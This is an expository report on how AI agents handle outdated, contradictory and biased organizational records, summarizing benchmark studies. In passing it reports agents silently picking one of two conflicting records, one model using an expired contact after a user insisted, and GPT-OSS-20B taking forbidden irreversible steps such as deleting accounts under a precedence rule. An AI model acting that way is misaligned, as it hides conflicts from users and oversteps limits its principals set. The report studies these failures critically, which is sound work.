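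Once the prompt states when a document expires, the model only has to compare two dates. In an experiment that supports this reading, Ahmed and colleagues copied the large models' internal representation of the answering date from one version of a prompt into the other. This transferred nearly all of the difference in preference between the two answers, while copying the representation of the document's own date did almost nothing. The components responsible also took part in ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. The experiment used only 20 selected cases per model, but it helps explain why a plain statement such as "valid until 31 January 2026" works so well.

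### Ranking documents by date

Another approach is to keep outdated documents out of the prompt. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders the retriever's top results, with this formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Similarity is the cosine similarity between question and document. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The last term adds 0.1 if the document contains explicit wording about one rule superseding another. Applied to the three passages from the hotel example, assuming that the train guide dates from 2026 and that none contains such wording, the formula gives:

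| Passage | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel policy, 2022 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.410 |
| Travel policy, 2026 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.905 |
| Guide to booking train tickets, 2026 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.820 |

The current policy now ranks first by a wide margin, but the train guide also ranks above the 2022 policy. If the company had never issued a new travel policy, the £110 limit in the 2022 policy would still apply, but the formula would rank that policy below an irrelevant guide because the policy is old.

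In tests with Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on law and medicine, the re-ranker lowered P by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were correct, a modest improvement that still left P between 53 and 61 percent. Without dates, three of the four comparisons improved by 1 to 4 points and one got slightly worse, but none of these changes was significant. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never put the current document first, which made it worse than having no re-ranker.

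### Facts that change quickly

Ahmed and colleagues chose the documents in these experiments. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead let models search the web. They asked 144 questions about facts that typically change within days or weeks. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70 percent correctly, up from 49 percent without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 65 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 49 percent.

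To find out why models failed, Hu and colleagues reran each failed question with only the pages that contained the answer, and then with those pages mixed in with the others. If a model succeeded in the first rerun and failed in the second, the other pages had distracted it. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 89 percent involved an error after the search and 28 percent involved an error in the search itself; some involved both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100 and 23 percent. They reviewed a few dozen failures per model, but for both models, errors after the search were more common than errors in the search.

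A controlled version with fixed sets of pages compares the kinds of distraction. GPT-5.4-mini answered 71 percent of the questions correctly when it saw only the right pages. Adding outdated pages lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, while adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages on a slightly different subject lowered it by 15.3. For a question about who has won the most Album of the Year awards, for example, a page from 2026 that names Taylor Swift is accurate and recent, but it answers a different question because it counts only performing artists.

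The loss of 6.3 points is much smaller than the rates Ahmed and colleagues report. The models and questions differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but much of the gap is probably because Hu and colleagues always included the right page, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the outdated document in their main test. An agent that retrieves both travel policies is in a much better position than one that retrieves only the old one.

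### "Prefer the newest document"

Many people would use the newest document when documents disagree, but this rule is reliable only if the dates are right, a later date means a later version, a newer document on a subject replaces the older one, and the question is about the present. The rule would settle the hotel question. Hu and colleagues found that it would also do very well on two earlier benchmarks, because nearly all the misleading pages in them are older than the correct page.

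Routine changes can make a file's date misleading, as when someone fixes a typo or moves an archive to a new server and gives every file the same date. Models can amplify such errors because they favour recent dates. Fang and colleagues added invented publication dates to search results and had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, rank them again. Every model promoted passages with newer dates, and one passage rose 95 places out of 100. The effect was smaller in the stronger models. Newer models also rely on dates. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

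The most recently dated document may describe an older version, because organizations maintain old versions alongside new ones. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, point out that the documentation for Python 3.6.15 is more recent than that for Python 3.8.10. Someone who uses 3.8 and takes the newest page gets instructions for an older version. Limiting the search to the version named in the question raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points over ordinary similarity search. A plain filter on version labels did about as well as a graph of document versions (85.5 against 86.1 percent).

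Assuming that a newer document replaces an older one is a mistake when the newer one only amends it or covers something else. Shah and colleagues gave models pairs of internet standards in which the newer had updated the older without replacing it. With only the titles, dates and summaries, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported a replacement in 8 of 48 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 6 and Claude Opus 4.5 in 9. The two titles were nearly identical in every error. Some errors were defensible because the newer standard introduced a new version of the same protocol. Still, companies have many documents with nearly identical titles, such as a travel policy for employees and another for contractors.

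Finally, people often ask about past events, as in expense claims, audits, complaints and lawsuits. Prior and colleagues tested models on 197 questions that can be answered correctly only from an earlier version of a German statute. On the questions that involve a single provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35 percent of cases on its own, 64 percent with web search, and 79 to 81 percent when the software first removed every version that was not in force on the date of the facts. With web search, models also did markedly better on questions set after October 2014 than on earlier ones. This is consistent with search engines returning the current text of a statute regardless of the date in question.

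Preferring the newest version is therefore a sensible tie-breaker between two versions of the same document when the question is about today and the dates are reliable. Otherwise, the agent should use the version that was in force when the events took place, so it needs to know their date. Prior and colleagues' software reads that date from the question. The question "What can I claim for Leeds?" doesn't include a date, so the agent should ask the employee when the stay took place. Deleting the 2022 policy, which is a matter for appraisal, would stop the agent from applying it to current stays, but the agent could then no longer answer correctly about a stay in January.

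### How far the results carry to newer models

The neutral-prompt rates of 30 and 37 percent come from small models released in 2024 and probably overstate the rates for the systems companies now buy. Ahmed and colleagues used their 12-model panel, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1, only to compare accuracy on recent and long-settled medical reversals. Their result for GPT-5.5 shows that a strong model can still abandon a correct answer, though the prompt probably pushed it to do so. None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026.

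*Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (Ding, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models with 1,573 questions about 30 synthetic company projects, each with its own chats, meetings, documents and code changes. One group of questions covers how a project changed, and some of these ask which version of each document is authoritative and which are superseded. Answers in this group are scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missing and extra items. GPT-5.6 Sol scored as follows on the whole group.

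| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whatever its own searches found | 57.3 |
| The full project history | 76.8 |
| Exactly the relevant documents | 82.7 |
| The relevant documents plus a statement of each record's status | 96.6 |

Unlike in Hu and colleagues' study, most of the loss came from searching, perhaps because the evidence in a company project is scattered over many chats and meetings. The gain from 82.7 to 96.6 is more relevant here. The condition that scored 96.6 nearly gave the model the answer, since Ding and colleagues had worked out each record's status in advance, but a well-kept register of policies would provide the same information.

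A stronger agent also helps. In a pilot on five of the projects, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 52.7 across all question types, while GPT-5.6 Sol with a simpler harness scored 28.5. But storing validity intervals doesn't help if the search misses the record. The memory system Graphiti, which attaches a validity interval to every fact, scored only 25.5 on the questions about change because it found less of the relevant evidence.

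As models improve, failures caused by a model's poor judgement should become rarer, but failures caused by missing information should not. If the person who wrote a document did not know when it would stop applying, no model can learn that date from the document, however capable it is.

### When the end date is missing

Organizations should record an end for every superseded document, since a stated end works so well, but somebody will forget a few. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the end is missing. They used four models as checkers, which read an answer and decided whether the document it cited had been superseded. Each checker saw the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new standards, and in some tests also a line from a register of replacements.

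With a correct register, the checkers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 citations of superseded standards. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the register, which left 24 superseded standards listed as "in force".

| Checker | Caught with no register | Caught with the faulty register | Caught with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
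| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

All four models did worse with the faulty register than with none, and they mostly passed the bad citations without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, barely helped. A warning that the register was incomplete restored the performance of the three stronger models, but they went back to reporting replacements where the newer standard had only updated the older one.

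An empty "valid until" field in company metadata creates the same trap. It can mean that the policy is still in force or that nobody filled in the field, and an agent can't tell which. Recording when a named person last confirmed that the policy still applied would distinguish the two. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) uses the term "retrieval-time validity" for whether a record is current when it is read. Agents also need to check this for facts in their own memory. A confirmation date makes the check possible for a policy like the hotel limit, as long as someone keeps confirming that the policy applies.

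## Contradictory and incomplete records

An organization can confirm that all its policies are current and still have two that disagree. Suppose the travel policy gives department heads the final decision on hotel claims above the £150 limit, while the finance manual gives that decision to the finance office. Neither document replaces the other, so an agent can't resolve the conflict by choosing the newer one.

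### Two conditions for a contradiction

*CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory when some situation falls within the scope of both and no single course of action can satisfy both.

A general rule and its exception do not contradict each other. Suppose a travel policy caps hotels at £150 a night, and its next clause raises the cap to £190 in London. The exception takes London out of the general rule's scope, so no stay falls under both caps. Someone who reads the clauses separately may think they conflict over a £180 room in London.

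Separate policies for different groups of staff can also look contradictory. Sami and colleagues give the example of a university with one leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff. These policies conflict only if someone belongs to both groups. If the university's definitions count a lecturer on a temporary contract as both faculty and temporary staff, the policies would contradict each other, but only for a few people.

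Rules that give two offices final approval contradict each other. If a department head approves a £180 claim and the finance office refuses it, either paying or rejecting the claim overrides a final decision. Rules that required both offices to approve would not conflict, because the employee could collect two signatures.

The definition fits permissions less well. If one policy allows staff to book their own hotels and another forbids it, an employee who leaves the booking to the travel desk satisfies both, so the policies do not strictly contradict each other. Sami and colleagues still count such pairs as contradictions, and they make up 201 of the 409 pairs in one of their three test collections. This is sensible for an agent that gives advice, because no answer to "May I book my own hotel?" agrees with both policies. A test of whether two records lead to different answers to the same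 question also covers records of fact, such as two sales systems that show different amounts for one deal.

### Why contradictions go unnoticed

Different people revise an organization's documents at different times, and someone who changes one rule can't easily check it against all the others. A collection of M clauses contains

M × (M − 1) / 2

pairs. One of Sami and colleagues' collections consists of 100 personnel documents from a local government. Its 1,755 clauses make 1,539,135 pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to compare them all. Even a single revised clause needs 1,754 comparisons, which would take about five hours.

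A contradiction is often not obvious from the wording. One clause may require a supervisor's approval for a request while another sends the same request to a different office, even if the clauses contain no opposite words. The contradiction between the department heads and the finance office could also last for years without causing trouble, as long as they happened to agree on every claim.

An agent doesn't normally make these comparisons either, because it searches for records relevant to a question. If an employee asks who can approve a £180 hotel, the search may return the travel policy and miss the finance manual, which might use the term "exceptional expenditure" instead. The agent then has no sign that the two documents conflict.

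### How CLASH searches for contradictions

CLASH checks a whole collection in advance. Its first stage uses little compute to reduce the number of pairs, and its second stage checks the remaining pairs more thoroughly.

In the first stage, a language model adds a sentence to each clause explaining what it does and whom it covers, which restores some of the context the clause loses outside its document. For example, "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchases. The software then converts each clause into a vector and looks for similar clauses.

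Similarity alone is a poor guide here, because a contradicting clause is close in topic but opposite in content. To correct for this, the model writes an imaginary clause h that would contradict the original clause c. For a rule that bars employees from scheduling leave in their final two weeks, h is a rule that allows it. The software scores each candidate x by its cosine similarity to both:

score(x) = 0.5 × sim(c, x) + 0.5 × sim(h, x)

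The method keeps the 25 best candidates for each clause. In the local government's collection, this leaves about 31,000 different pairs, or 2 percent of all possible pairs. A small model, GPT-5 mini, then discards any pair that is not plausibly contradictory, which left 490 pairs, including 92 of the 100 known contradictions.

In the second stage, a stronger model checks each remaining pair of clauses along with the five clauses before and after each clause in its source document, so its input includes any exception stated in the clause after a rule. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1, which took 73 seconds to check the 490 pairs.

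| Collection | What the model read | Contradictions found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government | The two clauses alone | 81 of 100 | 29 | .771 |
| Local government | The clauses and their surroundings | 76 of 100 | 5 | .840 |
| University | The two clauses alone | 43 of 50 | 29 | .705 |
| University | The clauses and their surroundings | 43 of 50 | 6 | .869 |

F1, given here on a scale from 0 to 1, is twice the number of contradictions found, divided by the number of pairs flagged plus the number of contradictions that exist. For the second row, that is 2 × 76 / (81 + 100) = .840. The extra context reduced the number of real contradictions found in the local government's documents by five and the number of false alarms by 24, which is worthwhile if a person has to review every flagged pair. But the reviewer might see more than five false alarms, because the count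 leaves out pairs that match an inserted clause with an unrelated real one.

On a third collection, of confidentiality agreements, CLASH's best F1 was .921. The abstract compares CLASH's range of .840 to .921 with "at most .340" for two simpler methods, but the gap is smaller for one of them in the detailed results. Prompting a model with whole documents scored .201 to .232. A model trained to classify pairs of sentences as contradictory or not, using pairs picked by CLASH's first stage, scored .611 on the local government's documents, .469 on the university's, and about .33 on the confidentiality agreements. CLASH was still clearly better on all three collections.

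CLASH does worst at finding contradictions between documents, the kind that separate authors are most likely to create. In the local government's collection, its second-stage models found 82 to 94 percent of contradictions within a document but only 55 to 59 percent of those between documents. Giving the second-stage model search tools did not help, and F1 on the local government's documents fell from .840 to .690. Sami and colleagues think the extra material gave the model unrelated reasons to explain a conflict away.

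They also wrote the contradictions in the two personnel collections, taking a real clause and composing an opposing one, for example by changing a deadline or giving the final approval to someone else. Earlier researchers had annotated the confidentiality agreements. Composed contradictions may be easier for CLASH to find than natural ones, since its first stage also composes an opposite.

It did find five real contradictions, which Sami and colleagues confirmed by hand. Three were in the rules of their own university, the University of South Florida:

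- Two policies name different forms for the same discrimination report.
- One regulation denies employees without permanent status the right to file a grievance over dismissal, while another lets them do so if the university has misapplied a regulation.
- One regulation requires an employee to be in pay status to receive any raise, but also guarantees certain raises to employees returning from unpaid leave.

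The other two were in the US Defense Department's rules for civilian staff. Two volumes require different performance ratings for the same bonus, and two give conflicting rules on whether people on a re-employment list come before military spouses in hiring. The five contradictions show that CLASH can find real ones, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many others these documents contain. The conflict over forms is also mild, because a cautious employee could file both.

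### What agents do when records disagree

When two records contradict each other, an agent can silently choose one, flag the disagreement, ask the user, or decline to answer. It can do the last three deliberately only if it has read both records and noticed that they differ.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicting figures in the files for 11 due-diligence reviews, in which an agent reads a company's documents and reports warning signs. Agents working alone read both figures in 50.2 percent of cases and flagged the conflict in 16.2 percent. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each flagged 16 percent, but Haiku missed most conflicts because it read both figures in only 21 percent of cases, while Luna read both in 70 percent and usually failed to flag the conflict.

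Requiring a lead agent to delegate all the reading made this worse. The group read both figures more often, in 68.7 percent of cases, but flagged the contradiction in only 13.2 percent. The agents doing the reading passed on both figures for about a third of the pairs they found, and an agent that sees only one figure has no reason to think anyone disputes it. The flagging rate was highest, at 24.2 percent, when the lead agent could both delegate and read the files itself.

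Models often miss a conflict between two passages even when both are in the prompt. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from EnterpriseRAG-Bench, tested 13 models on 309 conflicts, using questions from the logs of Chinese organizations. GPT-4.1 recognized the fewest conflicts, at 18.5 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 the most, at 44.3 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 26.9 percent. Only 27 of the conflicts occurred naturally, but the models did about as well on those as on the artificial ones. Stronger models have since replaced most of the 13.

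The best evidence on how often agents silently choose between conflicting records comes from *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026). Three open models each received a saved note about the user and a procedure from the developer that contradicted it. For example, the two might give different server addresses for the same task. The agent did not mention the conflict in 89.0 percent of 1,383 runs, pointed it out in 5.1 percent, and stopped to ask in 5.9 percent. Nearly all the cases of asking came from GPT-OSS-20B.

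The set-up partly explains why agents did not mention the conflict. In most runs the agent made only a tool call and wrote no text, whereas a deployed agent would usually report back after acting. But of the 506 runs that did produce text, 70 percent still did not mention the conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that open models acknowledged conflicting instructions even less often, flagging the conflict or hedging in at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one of the instructions.

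The silent choices were also partly arbitrary. When Pandey moved the developer's procedure closer to the user's request, all three models followed it more often on questions of fact and procedure. In a RAG system, the order of the passages usually depends on the retriever's ranking, so a small difference in similarity could determine which of two policies the agent follows.

Agents do better when the records make the conflict obvious. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 238 tasks. Two groups of these tasks involve an organization's or a user's records. In the personal assistant tasks, the agent finds an expired contact record and a valid one, and the user asks for the expired one. In the retail tasks, a customer gives an e-mail address that matches an account and a name that does not. The agent succeeds if it detects the conflict and takes no forbidden step,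 such as revealing account details.

| Model | Success when two records disagree | Success when a customer and a record disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 | 62% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 38% | 19% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 34% | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 12% |

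Lyu and colleagues count successes in which an agent asked a question together with those in which it flagged the conflict. Their transcripts do show that noticing a conflict is not always enough, because GPT-5.1 and some other models correctly worked out that a phone number had expired but used it anyway after the user insisted.

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out which record is right. It simulates 30 workplace projects in which people correct a figure in one place but leave earlier copies unchanged elsewhere. It also includes 87 questions that models cannot answer from the records and should decline. The table gives the share of correct responses for six of the ten models when the retriever supplied 10 or 50 records.

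| Model | Conflicts between sources, 10 records | Conflicts between sources, 50 records | Unanswerable, 10 records | Unanswerable, 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 55% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35% | 53% | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29% | 47% | 87% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 49% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23% | 36% | 76% | 71% |
| Kimi-VL-16B | 12% | 16% | 10% | 14% |

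Much of the failure on conflicting records came from search. Across the benchmark, the retriever found 41 percent of the necessary records when it returned 10 records and 57 percent when it returned 50. Some errors also came from misreading the records. In one project, a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a count of 23, while an older page still showed 32. Asked about the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, which was current but came from the wrong row.

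GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at resolving conflicts, but with 10 records it correctly declined 66 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 87 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini's rate fell to 75 percent with 50 records, perhaps because a larger set is more likely to contain something that resembles an answer. The older models that Miao and colleagues tested declined far less often, between 6.6 and 42.7 percent of the time, though the questions were different.

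### Facts missing from the official record

Declining is the right response when no record contains the answer. Often, though, the official record omits a fact that appears somewhere else, such as in a chat message or a recorded call. (Some omissions follow a pattern and affect particular groups of people, which is a form of bias.)

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on omissions of this kind. They work for Eon, which built the benchmark. Their software generates a fictional company with realistic copies of its business systems, including Salesforce for sales and contracts, Zendesk for support requests and Gong for recorded calls.

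One question is what service credit (a discount for poor service) a customer called Dovewood Analytics is "actually owed" on its contract. The contract ran from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024, and its credit field in Salesforce is set to 0. But in a call on 22 August 2024, the account manager promised the customer a credit of five percentage points, up to 15 percent in total, for each calendar month of the contract in which it had opened an urgent support ticket. The credit would run from the first such month.

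To work out the credit, the agent has to apply this rule to the tickets in Zendesk:

| Urgent ticket opened | Credit so far |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2023 | 5% |
| 1 March 2024 | 10% |
| 31 May 2024 | 15% |
| 18 September 2024 | 15% (20% before the cap) |

The credit starts in December 2023 and the contract ends in September 2024, which makes ten months, counting both months. The benchmark's answer is therefore 15 percent over ten months.

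That answer is debatable. The account manager said on the call that the credit was "not in the contract paperwork yet", and a real company might dispute whether an account manager could commit it to a discount. In Duranti's terms, the recording may be an authentic record of the promise without being a reliable record of what the company owes. A careful agent would report the promise, calculate its value and ask whether anyone had approved it. The benchmark would mark that response wrong unless it also gave 15 percent as the answer. Still, an agent that reports a credit of 0 without mentioning the call gives worse advice, whether or not the promise binds the company.

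The zero is also as ambiguous as an empty "valid until" field, since it may mean only that nobody entered a credit.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested 12 agents, pairing each of six models with each of two programs, only one of which let the model run code. Each agent made 24 runs, three on each of eight questions.

| Model | Correct runs without code | Correct runs with code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 15 |
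| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The calculations were not the main difficulty. On 27 other questions, whose rules were all stated in the question or in a document, the top four models in the table each got 22 to 25 right when they could run code. On the four questions that depended on a remark in a call, code made no clear difference, and Claude Fable 5.1 without code was correct in all 12 of its runs. Across all 12 agents, though, only 10 of 36 runs got the service credit right.

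These rates do not measure how often agents fail on ordinary business questions, because the benchmark includes only questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Gruenbaum and colleagues used one generated company and did not measure how well people do with the same systems.

### Identifying the system of record

To answer three of the eight questions, the agent has to work out which of several similar records the company relies on. Agents did worse on these than on the questions about calls.

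| Question | Evidence for the right record | Correct runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sales systems show different amounts for a deal. Which one is in the forecast? | A property on the HubSpot record names Salesforce as the system of record | 7 of 36 |
| Which of several renewal offers did the customer sign? | Only one offer was still valid on the signing date | 1 of 36 |
| Which engineer has the most open items on the product roadmap? | One roadmap project stopped changing when another replaced it | 0 of 36 |

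The paper's abstract reports 1 correct run in 84 on the renewal and roadmap questions, but its discussion reports 1 in 72. The correct figure is 1 in 72, because twelve agents ran each of the two questions three times, for a total of 72 runs. This total also matches the results for each question.

Agents chose the right renewal offer less often than the roughly one time in three expected from finding all three offers and picking one at random. Something evidently drew them to the wrong offer or kept them from finding the right one, but Gruenbaum and colleagues did not save the answers, so nobody can tell which. The Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra agents also searched less on the renewal and roadmap questions than on any others, and they never declined to answer. This is consistent with agents stopping their search once they found a plausible record.

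Claude Fable 5.1 chose the right sales system in all six of its runs, where a field named the system of record, but it failed every time on the two questions where it had to infer the right record from dates. A plain statement also helped with outdated documents. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest giving agents a written list of such facts, which new employees usually learn in their first weeks. They have not tested this, but it resembles stating each record's status, which helped in Ding and colleagues' tests.

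Such a list should name a system of record for each kind of fact, because no single system is authoritative about everything. Salesforce may be the system of record for deal amounts and Zendesk for the status of support tickets, while a signed contract takes precedence over a database field that summarizes it. Naming a system of record settles which entry to use when two conflict, but that entry may still be incomplete, as the credit field for Dovewood Analytics shows.

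### Choosing a record or reporting the conflict

If a closer reading removes the apparent conflict, the agent should answer without mentioning it. An employee going to London needs to know that the limit there is £190, and a warning that another clause gives £150 would only confuse them. The agent should also leave out a real conflict that does not affect the question. Someone who wants to claim £90 does not need to know about the dispute over who approves expensive hotels.

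If the conflict is real and the organization has said which record governs, the agent should follow that record and mention the other one. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) recommends this when a chat message or comment contradicts a record the company relies on, such as a ticket's status in Zendesk. Mentioning the other record takes only a sentence and lets the user notice if the official record is the wrong one.

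When an organization has not said which of two conflicting records governs, an agent should quote both and say who could decide between them, rather than choose one itself. If it tells one employee that the department head has the final say, it settles a question the company left open, and it may give the next employee the opposite answer. It should also report the conflict when other evidence suggests that the official record is incomplete, as with the promised credit.

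The main argument against reporting contradictions is that people stop reading warnings if they see too many. The risk is real. In Sami and colleagues' tests, models that searched whole documents for contradictions produced seven or eight false alarms for every real one. This is a good reason for an agent to report only the conflicts that would change its answer, but not to omit those as well.

Instructions for handling conflicts can help, but they can also make agents less safe. Miao and colleagues found that all 13 models recognized more conflicts when the prompt contained a rule for handling them, although the questions also differed between prompts with and without such a rule. Pandey instructed models to always put the developer's procedure ahead of the user's saved note. This made the two stronger models more consistent, but it had a dangerous side effect when the note forbade a step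 that the procedure required, such as deleting accounts or moving a database. In those runs, GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden step 28 percent of the time without the instruction and 90 percent with it. It also stopped to ask less often with the instruction. A rule of precedence should therefore make an exception for actions that are hard to undo, where the agent should stop and ask regardless of which record would normally take precedence.

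The person who asked the question usually can't correct the records. An employee who learns that two documents disagree about hotel approvals can choose whom to ask, but the next employee will encounter the same contradiction unless someone also tells the people who maintain the travel policy and the finance manual.

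## Biased records

The records behind an agent's advice can be up to date and consistent but still put some people at a disadvantage. Bias is a systematic skew for or against a group of people or a point of view. It can affect which events people record and how they word them. A model can also add its own bias when it reads an even-handed file. These three problems need different remedies, because better wording can't restore an event that nobody recorded, and editing the files won't fix a skew that comes from the model.

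### Complaints that nobody logged

Archivists call a gap in the historical record an "archival silence". The Society of American Archivists' dictionary applies the term to accidental as well as deliberate gaps, and to distorted as well as missing documents. *Archival Silences*, a collection of essays on archives in twelve countries, questions whether "silence" is too mild a word for destruction and concealment.

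In *The archival sliver* (2002), the South African archivist Verne Harris argues that archives reflect who holds power and help them keep it. Harris had represented the country's National Archives in an inquiry into how the apartheid state destroyed its records. The National Intelligence Service's headquarters alone destroyed about 44 tons of paper and microfilm in 1993. Harris describes the documents in an archive as a sliver of all the documents people once made, which are themselves only a sliver of what a society remembers.

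Most gaps in an organization's files have mundane causes. Suppose a housing association's web form automatically logs every heating complaint, but staff often handle phone complaints without recording them. If tenants in two buildings complain equally often, but those in one building are more likely to phone, the records will tend to show fewer complaints from that building.

| Building | Complaints made | Share logged | Complaints in the log |
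|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Court, where most tenants use the web form | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Oak Court, where most tenants are older and phone | 50 | 20% | 10 |

A manager asks an agent which building needs a new boiler first. The agent counts the entries correctly and recommends Elm Court. But the ratio in the log is the ratio of actual complaints multiplied by the ratio of logging rates:

40 / 10 = (50 / 50) × (80% / 20%) = 4

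The whole difference comes from the logging rates, which the log doesn't contain. In the case of the service credit promised to Dovewood Analytics, a recorded call contradicted the official record, but here there may be no such call to find. The agent's best chance is a record that someone made for another purpose, such as the phone system's call counts or the heating engineer's invoices. The association could also tell the agent how complaints reach the log, so that it can warn that the log undercounts people who phone. (Decisions about which records to keep can create similar gaps later, which is a problem for appraisal.)

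### How wording affects medical decisions

Medicine offers the best evidence on biased wording, because researchers can reword a note about a patient without changing the test results. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on fictional patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain but has no objective test. Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each condition. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing language, which doubts, blames or disparages the patient.

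| Type | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "still has 10/10 pain" | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" |
| Blame | "was not able to make the appointment" | "no-showed" |
| Disparagement | Has 8 to 10 pain crises a year and typically needs opioids | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" |

Each model chose among four treatments. The least intensive scored 0, the most intensive scored 100, and the two in between scored 50. For sickle cell disease, the choices ranged from an anti-inflammatory injection to a large dose of a strong opioid. The effect of the wording is the average score with the stigmatizing note minus the average with the neutral one. For a model that averaged 70 on neutral notes and 55 on stigmatizing ones, the effect would be −15. Huang and colleagues repeated each version of a note with 128 combinations of details such as name, age,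 gender and race.

All nine models tended to recommend less intensive treatment after reading stigmatizing notes, although some models' recommendations stayed fairly stable for some conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew with four sentences and again with seven. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, perhaps because the notes contained little objective evidence to counter the doubt, and smallest for sickle cell disease. Wording affected recommendations far more than patients' demographic details did, so a hospital that tested an agent only by changing patients' names and race would miss most of the problem.

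The models also filled in a questionnaire designed for clinicians, with questions about how much empathy they have for a patient and how likely the patient is to exaggerate. Scores fell for every model and every condition, and blame had the largest effect on this measure. These answers suggest that a model might describe the patient less favourably in a message to the patient or to other staff, though they don't show that the model dislikes anyone.

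A lower treatment score does not always mean worse care, because a large dose of opioids isn't right for everyone. But if two notes describe the same patient in the same condition, the recommendation shouldn't depend on which one the model reads.

Huang and colleagues say that they changed only the framing. They kept vital signs and laboratory results identical, but some of their substitutions changed other information. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while in the stigmatizing one he "frequently overuses" it and runs out early. The neutral cirrhosis note states that the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while the stigmatizing one reports that he "claims" this. Someone assessing him for a liver transplant would reasonably want to know whether anyone had confirmed it. Part of the measured effect may therefore be a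 sensible response to different information. That explanation doesn't apply to the word "insisting", which adds nothing about the patient's pain.

People respond to such wording too. In a 2018 experiment at a large teaching hospital, researchers randomly gave 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) one of two notes about a man with sickle cell disease. Both notes contained the same medical facts. Huang and colleagues reused much of the wording in their sickle cell note.

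| Measure | Neutral note | Stigmatizing note |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards the patient (7 to 35, higher is more positive) | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| Intensity of pain treatment, residents only (2 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.7 |

Many of these readers could recognize the slant. Only 45 percent of those who read the stigmatizing note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude to the patient, compared with 88 percent of those who read the neutral note. The slant evidently still affected the group as a whole.

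Huang and colleagues conclude that models "inherit and exacerbate" human bias. Their experiment supports "inherit" but not "exacerbate", because they did not test people and the 2018 study scored treatment differently. They also ran the main test with the models' reasoning off or at its minimum. More reasoning reduced but did not eliminate the effect in the most affected model for each condition, so the main results probably overstate the problem for agents that reason at length.

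### Bias that the model adds

An agent often summarizes a long file before anyone makes a decision, and the summary can be biased even if the file is not. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) took social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London council's records and made a second version of each that changed only the person's gender. For example, Mrs Smith, an 87-year-old woman with reduced mobility, became Mr Smith, an 87-year-old man with reduced mobility. Four models summarized both versions at six length settings, which produced 14,808 pairs of summaries.

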